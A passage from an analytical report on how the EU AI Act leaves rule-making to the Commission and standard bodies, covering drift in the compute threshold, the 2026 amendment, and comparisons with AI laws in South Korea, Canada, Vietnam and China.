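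| Decision that one model poses systemic risk | Can sue | The provider can sue, because the decision is addressed to it | Can't normally sue |

The table's last row favours developers most. Novelli and colleagues expect providers whose models fall below 10^25 operations to contest such decisions, perhaps as far as the Court of Justice. They see these challenges as both a necessary check on the Commission and a way for rich companies to delay the stricter duties. The delay may be shorter than they fear, since an action before the EU courts doesn't suspend a decision unless the judges order it.

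Nobody has a comparable right when the Commission decides not to act. If it leaves a dangerous model off the systemic-risk list, the people at risk can write to the Commission or to the Ombudsman, whose recommendations aren't binding. A member state or Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act, but would have to show that the Act required the Commission to decide otherwise.

Court challenges to delegated acts can take years, even when a government brings them. Austria sued over the delegated act on gas and nuclear energy in 2022, after Parliament failed to veto it, and the General Court dismissed the case in 2025. With a similar delay, a court could rule on an AI compute threshold that the Commission had already replaced.

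Secrecy makes some cases harder to prepare. In 2023 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release documents showing how individual states had voted in a committee, because the Commission hadn't shown that disclosure would seriously harm its decision-making. The Commission appealed. Voters can't easily blame their own government for supporting an implementing act until they can see how it voted.

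### Consent or expertise?

Whether these checks are good enough depends partly on what makes a rule legitimate. On one view, a rule is legitimate because the people it binds elected the bodies that agreed to it. On another, expertise, open participation and good results can also make a rule legitimate.

The case for consent is strongest where a rule decides who carries a risk. Voters can remove a member of Parliament who accepts a high rejection rate for suitable women, but not an expert on JTC 21 who does the same. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, argue that regulating AI means regulating power in society and is therefore a constitutional matter. If they are right, a product-safety model of rule-making is the wrong starting point, however competent the engineers are.

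Defenders of delegation can answer that the Parliament and the Council consented to it. They voted for the Act with its gaps, kept a veto over the rules that fill the most important ones, and can take the powers back. Legislation is also not always as open as its defenders suggest. Negotiators settled the wording of the Digital Omnibus in private, while anyone could read the drafts of the code for general-purpose models.

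The case for expertise goes back at least to the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who argued in the 1990s that independent regulators are legitimate where a policy can make everyone better off. Experts can take a longer view than elected politicians, who have reasons to think about the next election. But Majone thought that policies that take from one group to give to another should go to a majority vote.

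Majone's distinction is useful for the AI Act because it sorts questions rather than legal instruments. By his test, experts could settle the format of log files but not a limit on bias, even though the same committee may write standards on both. The test is hard to apply because someone must first sort the questions, and the people who write the standards have an interest in calling them technical.

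Participation doesn't replace a vote on questions of the second sort, because participants in drafting the code chose themselves, and those with paid staff could do more. It is also hard to point to results at present, because the main high-risk duties haven't started, and judging whether a bias rule worked would require agreement on the measure of fairness that the rule was supposed to settle.

### Which reforms would help?

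The easiest useful reform would be for the Commission and the code's chairs to publish reasons for each important change between drafts. If they had explained in a sentence why large-scale discrimination was removed from the list of systemic risks, outsiders could have checked whether the argument came from the Act or from a company. Over time, such records would also show how often members of Parliament win changes without a veto. Drafters can't answer every comment, but they could group the comments and explain only the changes that add, remove or weaken a duty. Negotiators might speak less freely if reasons were published, though a published reason needn't name the person who offered it.

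The Commission set the 10^23 figure without a vote. Giving Parliament a right to object to guidelines would address this. *Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking* proposes a general veto over executive rules, which would go further but require a treaty change that every member state must ratify. Smaller reforms can also stall, as happened when the Commission proposed in 2017 to change how the appeal committee works. Six years later, Parliament and the Council were still far apart.

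A veto over all guidelines would also add to a workload that Parliament already struggles with, and the Commission could avoid the veto by publishing its views as answers to frequently asked questions. A narrower right looks better. If a committee of Parliament objected to a guideline that determines who the Act covers, the Commission would have to reply publicly within, say, two months, and either change the text or defend it. The legislature could add this right to the AI Act without amending the treaty.

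The people most affected rarely see a draft in time, and paid seats for civil society would address this. The EU already funds four organisations to take part in standard-setting, but their grants have to cover every subject, not only AI. A fund for groups that represent job applicants, patients or asylum seekers would let them send someone to every working group meeting. The Commission would then be paying some of its own critics, which could make them cautious. Others might object that the fund pays for lobbying, a complaint some members of Parliament made in 2025 about EU grants to environmental groups. An independent panel could choose the recipients, and multi-year grants would make it harder to punish a group for its criticism.

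Expiry dates are less promising. The Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act have five-year terms that renew by default. If renewal needed a vote, Parliament would have to look at how the Commission had used each power, but the power over the compute threshold could also lapse by accident if the agenda were crowded. Expiry dates would be riskier for guidelines. The Commission is often late, and if the 10^23 figure expired before a replacement was ready, small developers would lose the clearest indication they have of whether the Act applies to them. A fixed review date, with the old text staying in force until the Commission replaces it, would avoid that.

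## Have the rules drifted from what was voted?

The AI Act has partly drifted from what was voted. Its threshold for systemic risk is still 10^25 operations, but it now covers many times more models than when Parliament and the Council agreed on it in December 2023. A newly elected Parliament and the Council softened some duties in 2026 and added new bans. The Commission's texts have narrowed the Act in some places and widened it in others.

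### What "drift" can mean

Political scientists use "drift" for three different things. One is bureaucratic drift, which Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described in the late 1980s. Officials who receive a power from the legislature use it to move the rules towards what they want, and the legislature may be unable to undo this. Suppose Parliament wanted ten reporting duties, the Council wanted two, and they settled on six. If the Commission then interprets the law as requiring only four, the Council is closer to what it first wanted and has no reason to help Parliament restore the other two. Unlike most officials, the Commission also has the advantage that a law to overrule it normally has to start with its own proposal.

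In a 2004 study of the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker described policy drift, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed. For example, a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less as prices rise.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle wrote in 1989 about coalition drift, which happens when a later legislature with a different majority weakens or changes what an earlier one agreed. They argued that a legislature can limit bureaucratic drift by controlling officials tightly through vetoes and expiry dates, but that its successors inherit these controls and may use them for other ends.

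| Kind of drift | Who causes it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | The Commission, or others who write the later texts | A later text gives an article a narrower or wider meaning than its wording supports |
| Policy | Nobody in particular | The same wording covers far more or fewer cases than at the vote, and the people who could update it haven't |
| Coalition | A later Parliament or Council | An amendment weakens the earlier agreement in ways that new facts don't explain |

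### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into training AI models, keeps a list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Four of them, from three companies, were out or announced when negotiators settled the Act in December 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Act requires more than 10^25 operations, and Inflection-2's developer reported almost exactly that amount, so only three of the models may have exceeded the threshold.

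Later counts rose quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found one officially reported model, Inflection-2 again, and several others based on outside estimates. By early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted around 20. Epoch AI's latest list, from mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 developers. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch can't rule them out.

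The total is approximate because many developers don't publish their training figures. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred the figure from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But even if a third of the 33 were below the threshold, the number would still have grown more than fivefold in about 18 months.

### How fast will the number grow?

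The answer depends on how many developers train models somewhat smaller than the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that from 2017 to 2023, each tenfold band of model size received about ten times as much total computation as the band below it. Each model in the higher band also used about ten times as much, so the bands contained about the same number of models. The paper forecasts 14 to 16 new models a year in the top band, which covers models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest.

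In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the median scenario has the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. That is 0.66 of a tenfold step, since log10(4.6) is 0.66. With about 15 new models a year in each band, the number of new models above a fixed threshold is roughly:

*new models in a year* = 15 × log10(*largest run* / 10^25)

The largest run moves another 0.66 of a band away from the threshold each year, so each year brings about ten more new models than the last. The table starts with about 20 models at the beginning of 2025 and with Grok-3, which Epoch estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, as that year's largest run.

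| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^25 | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 25 | 45 |
| 2026 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 35 | 80 |
| 2027 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 45 | 125 |
| 2028 | 4.5 × 10^28 | 55 | 180 |

The sum gives about 33 models for the middle of 2025, which matches Epoch's list. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Their forecast isn't an independent check, because the figure of 15 comes from their paper, but they also modelled the industry's future computing power.

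Even if the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, the total at the end of 2028 would still be about 155. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also help only for a while. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the largest run grows tenfold in about 18 months, so the higher threshold would return the yearly number of new models to its level about 18 months earlier.

These counts include models the Act won't cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some models never reach the EU market and that it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. They also expect some undercounting, since a company that modifies a model can become a provider too. Models on the EU market before August 2025, including most of the 33, have until August 2027 to comply.

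### Does the threshold still do its job?

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the threshold should "single out the most advanced models", which at the time came from a handful of companies.

By that measure, the threshold works much less well than it did. In December 2023 the largest known training run, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used five times the threshold. Grok-3 used 46 times the threshold in early 2025, and at the growth rate above, the largest run of 2026 would use about 200 times. A model just over the threshold is no longer close to the most advanced models, yet the Act still presumes that it matches them. The rule has held up better by number of companies, since the 33 models come from 12 developers, within the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the code's safety chapter had in mind.

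Someone who sees the threshold as a line beyond which models become dangerous would instead conclude that it is too high and that some dangerous models fall below it. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms make training between 1.8 and 5.3 times as efficient each year, which compounds to between 6-fold and 150-fold over three years. A model trained with 10^25 operations today may therefore be as capable as one that would have needed between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 in 2023. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* warns that developers can avoid the stricter duties by using techniques that raise capability without adding much training computation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 operations.

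It is fairly certain that the threshold has drifted, but whether 10^25 is now too low or too high depends on which of the two views of its purpose one takes. Neither view supports leaving it unchanged. The present figure would be right only if the two effects cancelled out, which could happen if society learned to cope with more capable models, a possibility the Commission mentions.

The Commission hasn't used its power to change the threshold by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council left it unchanged when they amended dozens of other provisions in 2026. This matches Hacker's account of drift, in which a rule's effect changes because the people who could update it don't.

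### The yearly reviews of the two lists

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out a yearly review in which the Commission checks whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses are out of date.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for the first review. The European Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. The report gives 2026 as the due date for the second review.

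For the report, the Commission consulted member states through the AI Board, ran a public consultation that drew 547 responses, and reviewed 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected from the media between January 2024 and May 2025. Most member states saw no need for changes because the rules were so new. Nearly half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that the Act bans or might need to ban.

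The review found one gap in the bans. Article 5 didn't cover systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Commission proposed no change to Annex III, but marked several uses for monitoring:

- tenant screening, the example used earlier to show how the Commission could extend the list
- AI companions and mental-health chatbots
- debt collection
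- political disinformation

A new high-risk area for companion chatbots may have to wait, because the Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

The report is less reassuring because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question about a list as satisfied with that list, and because the incident data ended almost a year before publication, which is a long time for AI.

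The review probably didn't cause the new bans. Parliament had voted for a ban on sexual deepfakes in March 2026, two months before the report came out. The Commission's legal analysis may still have helped, because according to Bertuzzi the Commission had already told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, that the existing bans didn't cover these images.

It is too early to say that Annex III has drifted. The duties for the listed uses start in December 2027, so the list has no effects yet that could change. But if the Commission is still only monitoring tenant screening in 2029, the case for policy drift will be much stronger.

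### Did a new majority weaken the Act?

The Parliament elected in 2019 passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The new Parliament, elected that June, adopted the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Counting abstentions, the share in favour fell from 85% to 65%.

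The final text also had less support than Parliament's negotiating position in March, which won 569 votes. Votes against rose only from 45 to 57, but abstentions rose from 23 to 174. Many members evidently disliked the compromise but didn't want to stop it. The totals don't show why, since members could have abstained because they thought the law weakened the Act too much or because they thought it didn't simplify it enough.

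The votes alone can't show coalition drift. It helps to separate out the changes that new facts would have forced the new majority to make anyway. The high-risk rules were postponed because the standards were late, and the earlier majority might well have postponed them too. But the delay has a lasting effect, because more systems will now qualify for the exemption for those already on the market. The European Union made clear that a company can keep selling new units of an exempt type and model. A CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 would have had to comply under the 2024 dates, but now it may never have to unless its maker redesigns it or intends it for public authorities.

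Two changes are the best evidence of coalition drift, because late standards don't explain them. One is the revision of the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025 and needs no standard. The other is the legislature's decision to take machinery out of most of the Act. The table compares both with what the Commission asked for in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

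| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies lose the general duty, and the Commission and member states promote literacy instead | Companies must support their staff's learning, but needn't guarantee any level |
| Systems exempted from the high-risk duties | Providers must register them | No registration | Registration stays, with less information |
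| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | Guidelines on how the two laws fit together | Requirements move to the machinery regulation |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |

Parliament and the Council accepted only part of what the Commission proposed on literacy and registration, but went further than it had asked on machinery. Under the literacy rules, for example, a supermarket that uses CV-sorting software still has to train its recruiters in some way, but a short course may now be enough even if they learn little from it.

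Other parts of the Act became stricter. The AI Office can now enter the premises of the companies it supervises, copy their records, question staff and impose daily penalties for failing to cooperate. A company that sells an AI system must also give documents and technical access to a customer who turns it into a high-risk system, unless the company has clearly ruled out such a change. The company can be fined for refusing.

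Supporters present the amendment as a fix to the existing law. In the preamble, the European Union describes the changes as targeted and says they will help companies comply without lowering protection. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, and called its amendments "technical in nature".

Critics can object that the Commission used that description to justify skipping an impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. But the choice between making companies or governments responsible for AI literacy looks like a policy option. The Commission also argued that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it kept the scope and the main requirements the same. The final law changed the scope by narrowing the definition of a safety component.

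Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* criticised Parliament's first draft report for putting "no real brake" on the Commission's ambitions. That was fair, since the draft made only minor changes, but it fits the outcome less well because Parliament later secured both the new ban and fixed dates.

The amendment weakens the literacy duty and widens the bans. Whether the Act as a whole is weaker depends on what one values in it. Protection from abusive images is stronger than the 2024 majority had agreed, but job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections, and some of the tools that assess them will be exempt even then. A new majority that simply opposed the Act would probably not have given the AI Office more powers, so coalition drift describes only part of the amendment.

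### Do the later texts keep the meaning of the articles?

Bureaucratic drift is the hardest kind to test for, because many of the Act's articles are vague and making them precise means choosing among several meanings. The table covers the later texts that go furthest in interpreting the Act.

| Later text | Article it interprets | Effect on the meaning | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines: 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model | 3(63), "significant generality" | Narrower | Depends on how much weight the preamble has |
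| Code of practice: no separate entry for large-scale discrimination | 55, systemic risks | Narrower or the same | Depends on the preamble too |
| Code of practice: outside evaluators by default | 55, model evaluation | Wider | Clear from the wording, though the code is voluntary |
| Implementing act: interim orders before proceedings | 93, restricting a model | Wider | Depends on whether the power already covered urgent cases |
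| Commission's Q&A: some duties apply during development | 2(8) and 55 | The same | Fairly certain |
| Article 112 report: the old bans don't cover sexual deepfakes | 5(1)(a) and (b) | The same | Fairly certain |

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 training operations is the clearest case of narrowing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the Act's definition is broad, and that some models pass the preamble's test of a billion parameters but fail the Commission's. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. It passes the preamble's test but falls below the Commission's threshold. The 10^22 threshold in the consultation draft would have included it.

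A preamble doesn't bind anyone, the figure is only indicative, and the Commission will still judge each case separately. But the Commission also says it will base its enforcement on these guidelines, so a developer in that position can expect to be left alone. The narrowing will matter less over time, because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI already counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025.

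The European Commission argued in early 2025, before the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, that some duties start before a model goes on the market. This reading looks right for development inside the laboratory. Article 52 supports it as well as Article 55, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* pass the threshold, which can happen during training.

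The Commission's handling of sexual deepfakes is the best evidence against bureaucratic drift. It concluded that the existing ban on manipulative AI didn't cover the systems that make them, because those systems don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The Commission could have stretched the ban, and many people would have welcomed that, but instead the legislature wrote a new one.

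The two clearest examples of widening add to the checks on the largest developers, while the clearest example of narrowing spares small ones. This pattern would suit a Commission that wants more control over a few big companies and less paperwork for everyone else, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would expect officials to have such preferences of their own. It would also suit the legislature, which asked for lighter treatment of small firms throughout the Act. Six examples are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

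Article 7(3) lets the European Commission remove a use from Annex III only if it no longer poses any *significant* risk. One sentence in the Commission's Article 112 report paraphrases this as no longer posing a *high* risk, which is an easier test to pass. The paraphrase has no legal effect and may be a slip. But if the Commission ever relied on it in a delegated act, Parliament and the Council would have to notice the difference before their time to object ran out.

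## How much do AI laws in Asia and Canada leave to the executive?

South Korea and Vietnam give their governments more freedom to decide whom an AI law covers than the EU gives the Commission. A Canadian bill would have given the government even more freedom, but it never became law. China has no general AI act, but its ministries write binding AI rules. Japan's act puts so few duties on companies that its government has few details to set.

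Four questions bring out the differences. Who decides which systems the law covers? Who sets the numbers? Can the legislature block the detailed rules? Must the government consult outsiders before writing them? (In the EU, the legislature wrote the list of high-risk uses and can veto changes to it and to the compute threshold, but it has no veto over standards or guidelines.)

### What South Korea's act left to later texts

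South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The executive fills in the details. The president issues a binding decree, and the Ministry of Science and ICT can add binding "notices" on points that the Act leaves to it. The ministry also publishes guidelines. Only these are non-binding, although Andrew Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, calls both the decree and the guidelines "interpretive rather than legally binding".

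| Subject | What the Act settles | What later texts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Areas where AI can be "high-impact" | Ten areas, plus any that a decree adds | The list in the Act still stands |
| Whether a particular system is high-impact | The company must check before offering it | Criteria in the decree and a two-step test in the guidelines |
| Compute threshold for safety duties | A decree sets it | 10^26 operations, with two further conditions |
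| How to carry out the safety duties | A ministry notice sets out the methods | A draft notice in August 2026 |
| Foreign companies that need a Korean representative | A decree sets the criteria | Revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea |
| Fines | Up to 30 million won, less than €20,000 | None during the first year |

The ministry itself announced the delay in fines, whereas the EU had to pass a law to postpone its high-risk duties. The ministry can still order companies to correct violations during the delay.

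Article 2 lists the ten areas, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). They include energy, medical devices, transport, pupil assessment, and decisions such as hiring and lending. The Korean government can add by decree any other area with a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights, whereas the Commission has to fit a new use into one of the EU's eight areas. If companion chatbots turned out to be harmful, the government could bring them under the Act without asking the Assembly.

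South Korea's president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, only one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. The main guidelines followed the next day, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. However, companies had been able to read a draft decree since September 2025, and MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would keep it largely unchanged.

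### How the decree narrowed the compute rule

The Act requires companies to identify and reduce risks if the computation used to train their AI exceeds a threshold set by decree, as the legal directory Chambers summarises Article 32. The government chose 10^26 operations after looking at the figure used in the United States. (Some English summaries say "operations per second", which is a mistake, since the threshold counts all the operations used in training.)

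The decree also added two conditions that don't follow from the word "threshold". The AI must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. A company has the safety duties only if its AI meets the threshold and both of these conditions.

The Korean threshold is therefore a strict minimum, while the European one only creates a presumption. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations falls outside Korea's Article 32 however dangerous it is. The rough formula used earlier to project the EU's figures gives about 30 models worldwide above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026, compared with about 80 above 10^25. Korea's other two conditions would further reduce the number of models that Article 32 covers.

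Under the condition on advanced technology, older models drop out as the most capable ones improve, without anybody amending the decree, so the rule should go out of date more slowly than the EU's fixed figure has. But in practice the ministry will have to judge which models are still among the most advanced.

It is debatable whether a decree may add such conditions. Under Article 75 of South Korea's constitution, the president can issue decrees only on matters that an act delegates with a specific scope. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act delegates a threshold, and the government could argue that all three conditions together define it. Korean courts can review a decree when a case depends on it, but AI developers have no reason to sue over the two added conditions because they benefit from them.

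### A draft notice on how to count

The ministry's draft notice sets out which computation counts towards the 10^26 threshold. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, criticised the draft in comments of 24 August 2026. According to those comments, developers would have to count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but could leave out computation that didn't "substantially contribute" to better performance. The draft doesn't define that phrase.

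Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another company fine-tunes it for medical use with a further 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If the model meets the other conditions and the change counts as substantial, the second company takes on every safety duty for the model's whole life, including the original training, which it never saw. The original developer has no such duties, because its model stayed below the threshold. The Business Software Alliance wants the second company's duties limited to the risks that its changes create, as the EU's guidelines do for companies that modify a general-purpose model. The request is reasonable, but it would leave nobody responsible for the risks of the original training.

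The draft also requires a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. After that report, the company has seven days to describe its initial response and 15 days to explain the outcome. The lobby group considers these deadlines too short and says it is unclear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or when it confirms one. The answer could affect companies more than a small change to the compute threshold, but the Assembly won't vote on either.

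### Does a human reviewer take a system off the list?

The guidelines may have narrowed the Act the most, although they have the least legal force. Under them, an AI system is high-impact only if it is used in one of the listed areas and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Eichen thinks the guidelines added the second condition, because the Act's wording suggests that every system in a listed area is high-impact. The CSET translation doesn't support this reading, since Article 2 itself requires a potential for significant impact.

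The guidelines added a large role for human review. A system generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if that person merely approves the output.

Suppose the CV-sorting software in the earlier examples shortlists 60 of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads those 60 CVs carefully before choosing whom to interview. A person has reviewed the 60, but the software made the final decision on the other 940, because nobody read their applications. The vendor or employer itself has to decide which group matters. It can ask the ministry to confirm the result, but the ministry's answer wouldn't bind a court. The vendor wouldn't face this question under the EU Act, since a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

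In January 2026 the South Korean government described high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors and said that no domestic service yet qualified, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Self-driving cars that need no driver in normal conditions might qualify later. Article 2, however, names hiring and loan decisions as examples and doesn't mention full automation. If the government is right about existing services, one of the Act's main chapters applied to none of them when it took effect.

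Companies have found this less clear than the government made it sound. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported a lawyer's criticism that it was still uncertain who had which duties, and that victims had too few ways to get redress when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

### Who can stop a Korean decree?

In South Korea, the government must send the National Assembly each new decree, and the responsible committee can examine whether it fits the act it was made under. If the committee finds that it doesn't, the Assembly can pass a resolution asking the government to deal with the problem. The government must report back but can leave the decree unchanged. In 2015 the Assembly voted for a stronger power to demand changes, but President Park Geun-hye vetoed the bill, arguing that it would violate the separation of powers.

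Korean law requires consultation. The government normally has to publish a draft decree for at least 40 days and a draft notice for at least 20. According to Chambers, the ministry held more than 70 rounds of consultation on the AI decree before releasing its first draft.

Those talks didn't settle the dispute. Lee (2025), in the business newspaper *Hankyung*, summed up the reactions to the draft as "effectively unregulated" on one side and "detrimental to competitiveness" on the other. The US think tank ITIF took industry's side in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), objecting to broad definitions and calling the compute threshold a blunt obligation. The final threshold and the test of human review suggest that companies got more of what they wanted, but the public comments can't have been the reason for the 10^26 figure, which was already in the September draft.

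The Assembly's real power is to amend the Act, and it passed a first substantial amendment before the Act had taken effect. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) show new articles on support for AI use and research institutes, and none on safety. The amendment needed another decree, which the government approved on 14 July 2026. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the decree settles, among other things, which products get priority in public procurement and who counts as "AI-vulnerable".

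Members of the Assembly also want to change the safety rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would classify AI that assigns jobs and tasks to workers as high-impact. The government could do this by decree, so the bill looks like an attempt to force a decision it hasn't made. Another would let the state designate dangerous models, a power the Commission already has in the EU.

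The ministry is working on its own revision. In March 2026 it set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations, whose members include the Business Software Alliance. By September a team was drafting articles (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). The national AI strategy committee decided on 6 November to amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, except on defence and security, which the Act doesn't cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The executive will therefore probably write much of the text that the Assembly votes on next, as the Commission did for the Digital Omnibus.

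### Canada's bill without a definition

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, most of which dealt with privacy. The bill put its main duties on people responsible for "high-impact systems". The law firm Alexander Holburn explains that the bill defined these as AI systems that meet the criteria in regulations, but no such regulations existed. In Canada the cabinet makes regulations, formally as the Governor in Council. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the bill "more in the nature of an authorising framework", with most of the detail left for later.

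In its 2023 *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the Canadian government defended leaving parts of the act to regulations. It planned about two years of consultation and drafting after the bill passed, so that the regulations could keep up with the technology and involve the people they affected. This is a reasonable argument for leaving technical detail to regulations, but a much weaker one for leaving them the definition of a high-impact system, because Parliament would have approved duties and penalties without knowing whether they applied to a recruiter, a hospital or a music app.

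Critics put this objection to the House of Commons industry committee, which began hearing witnesses in autumn 2023. They also objected that the minister in charge of promoting the AI industry would enforce the law, helped by a commissioner from the minister's department. They added that the government had consulted the public too little before introducing the bill.

The government gave way on the definition. On 28 November 2023, Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee the full text of amendments that would write seven classes of high-impact system into the bill. They covered:

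- employment
- access to services
- biometric data
- online content
- health care
- courts and tribunals
- policing

The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems and strengthened the commissioner's role. By then the committee had heard from many witnesses, who had commented on a bill whose central definition the government was about to replace.

With these changes, the bill would have resembled the AI Act, with a list in the law that the executive could extend. But the executive's power would have been wider than the Commission's. According to the law firm Fasken (2023), the cabinet would have had to consider how severe and widespread the harm from a new class could be, including harm to human rights, but the new class would not have needed to be as risky as a listed one or belong to a fixed area.

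Parliament would have had little control over these additions. A joint committee of the two houses reviews Canadian regulations, mostly on legal grounds such as whether the cabinet exceeded its powers, and doesn't judge whether they are good policy. It can start a process to revoke a regulation, which succeeds if both houses agree. Cabinet policy normally requires the government to publish draft regulations for comment.

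The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, before the committee had finished its work. Rewriting the vague first text had delayed the committee, as had members' disagreements about the privacy parts.

The government that took office in 2025 didn't reintroduce the bill that year. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". That left a voluntary code for generative AI, which the government issued in September 2023 while the bill was before Parliament, and a directive on federal departments' own use of automated decisions, also issued by the executive. The bill had left too much to the cabinet, but without an act the cabinet doesn't even have a list or criteria to follow.

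### Vietnam's law came before its list

Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025 as a framework, to be completed by the government, the prime minister and the science ministry (Baker McKenzie (2026)). The instruments arrived in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The ministry opens consultation on a draft list of high-risk systems |
| 1 March | The law takes effect |
| 1 May | Decree 142 takes effect, with rules for sorting systems into three risk levels |
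| 30 June | The prime minister issues the list, Decision 33 |
| 15 August | The list takes effect |

The law had therefore been in force for five and a half months before its high-risk category had an official list. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that the list was still missing when Decree 142 came out, but the decree gave companies some idea of how the classification would work.

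The list names 46 systems, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law gives existing systems in education, health care and banking 18 months from March 2026 to comply (until September 2027), and other existing high-risk systems 12 months (until 1 March 2027). Because the prime minister issued the list late, the maker of an existing system outside the three sectors has only six and a half months between the list taking effect and the deadline, instead of the 12 that the legislature set.

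Vietnam nevertheless finished its list quickly. The ministry consulted on it in February, and companies could read the final version in July. But the prime minister can replace the list by another decision, without a vote in the National Assembly. The Assembly can annul a government document that conflicts with a law, but this is a poor safeguard because the law lets the prime minister set the list.

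### China's rules come from ministries

China has no general AI act. The nearest thing at the level of a statute is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes it as part of an amendment that affirms state support for AI development. The duties for companies are in "measures", binding rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China usually issues together with other ministries. They include measures on generative AI, from July 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content, which have applied since September 2025. (The law firm Haynes Boone dates the labelling measures to December 2025, which looks like a mistake.)

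The newest measures cover human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The authorities opened a draft for comment on 27 December 2025, adopted the measures on 10 April 2026 and brought them into force on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process took 200 days. The European Commission has so far only marked such chatbots for monitoring.

Much of the detail in China's rules is in technical standards, including most of the numbers. Under a 2024 text from the national cybersecurity standards committee, providers of generative AI must not train on data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Their model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse. The committee works under the direction of the authorities that issue the measures, so China avoids the EU's problem of private bodies making political choices. But the state decides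 which answers count as harmful, including political ones, and no independent body checks the standard.
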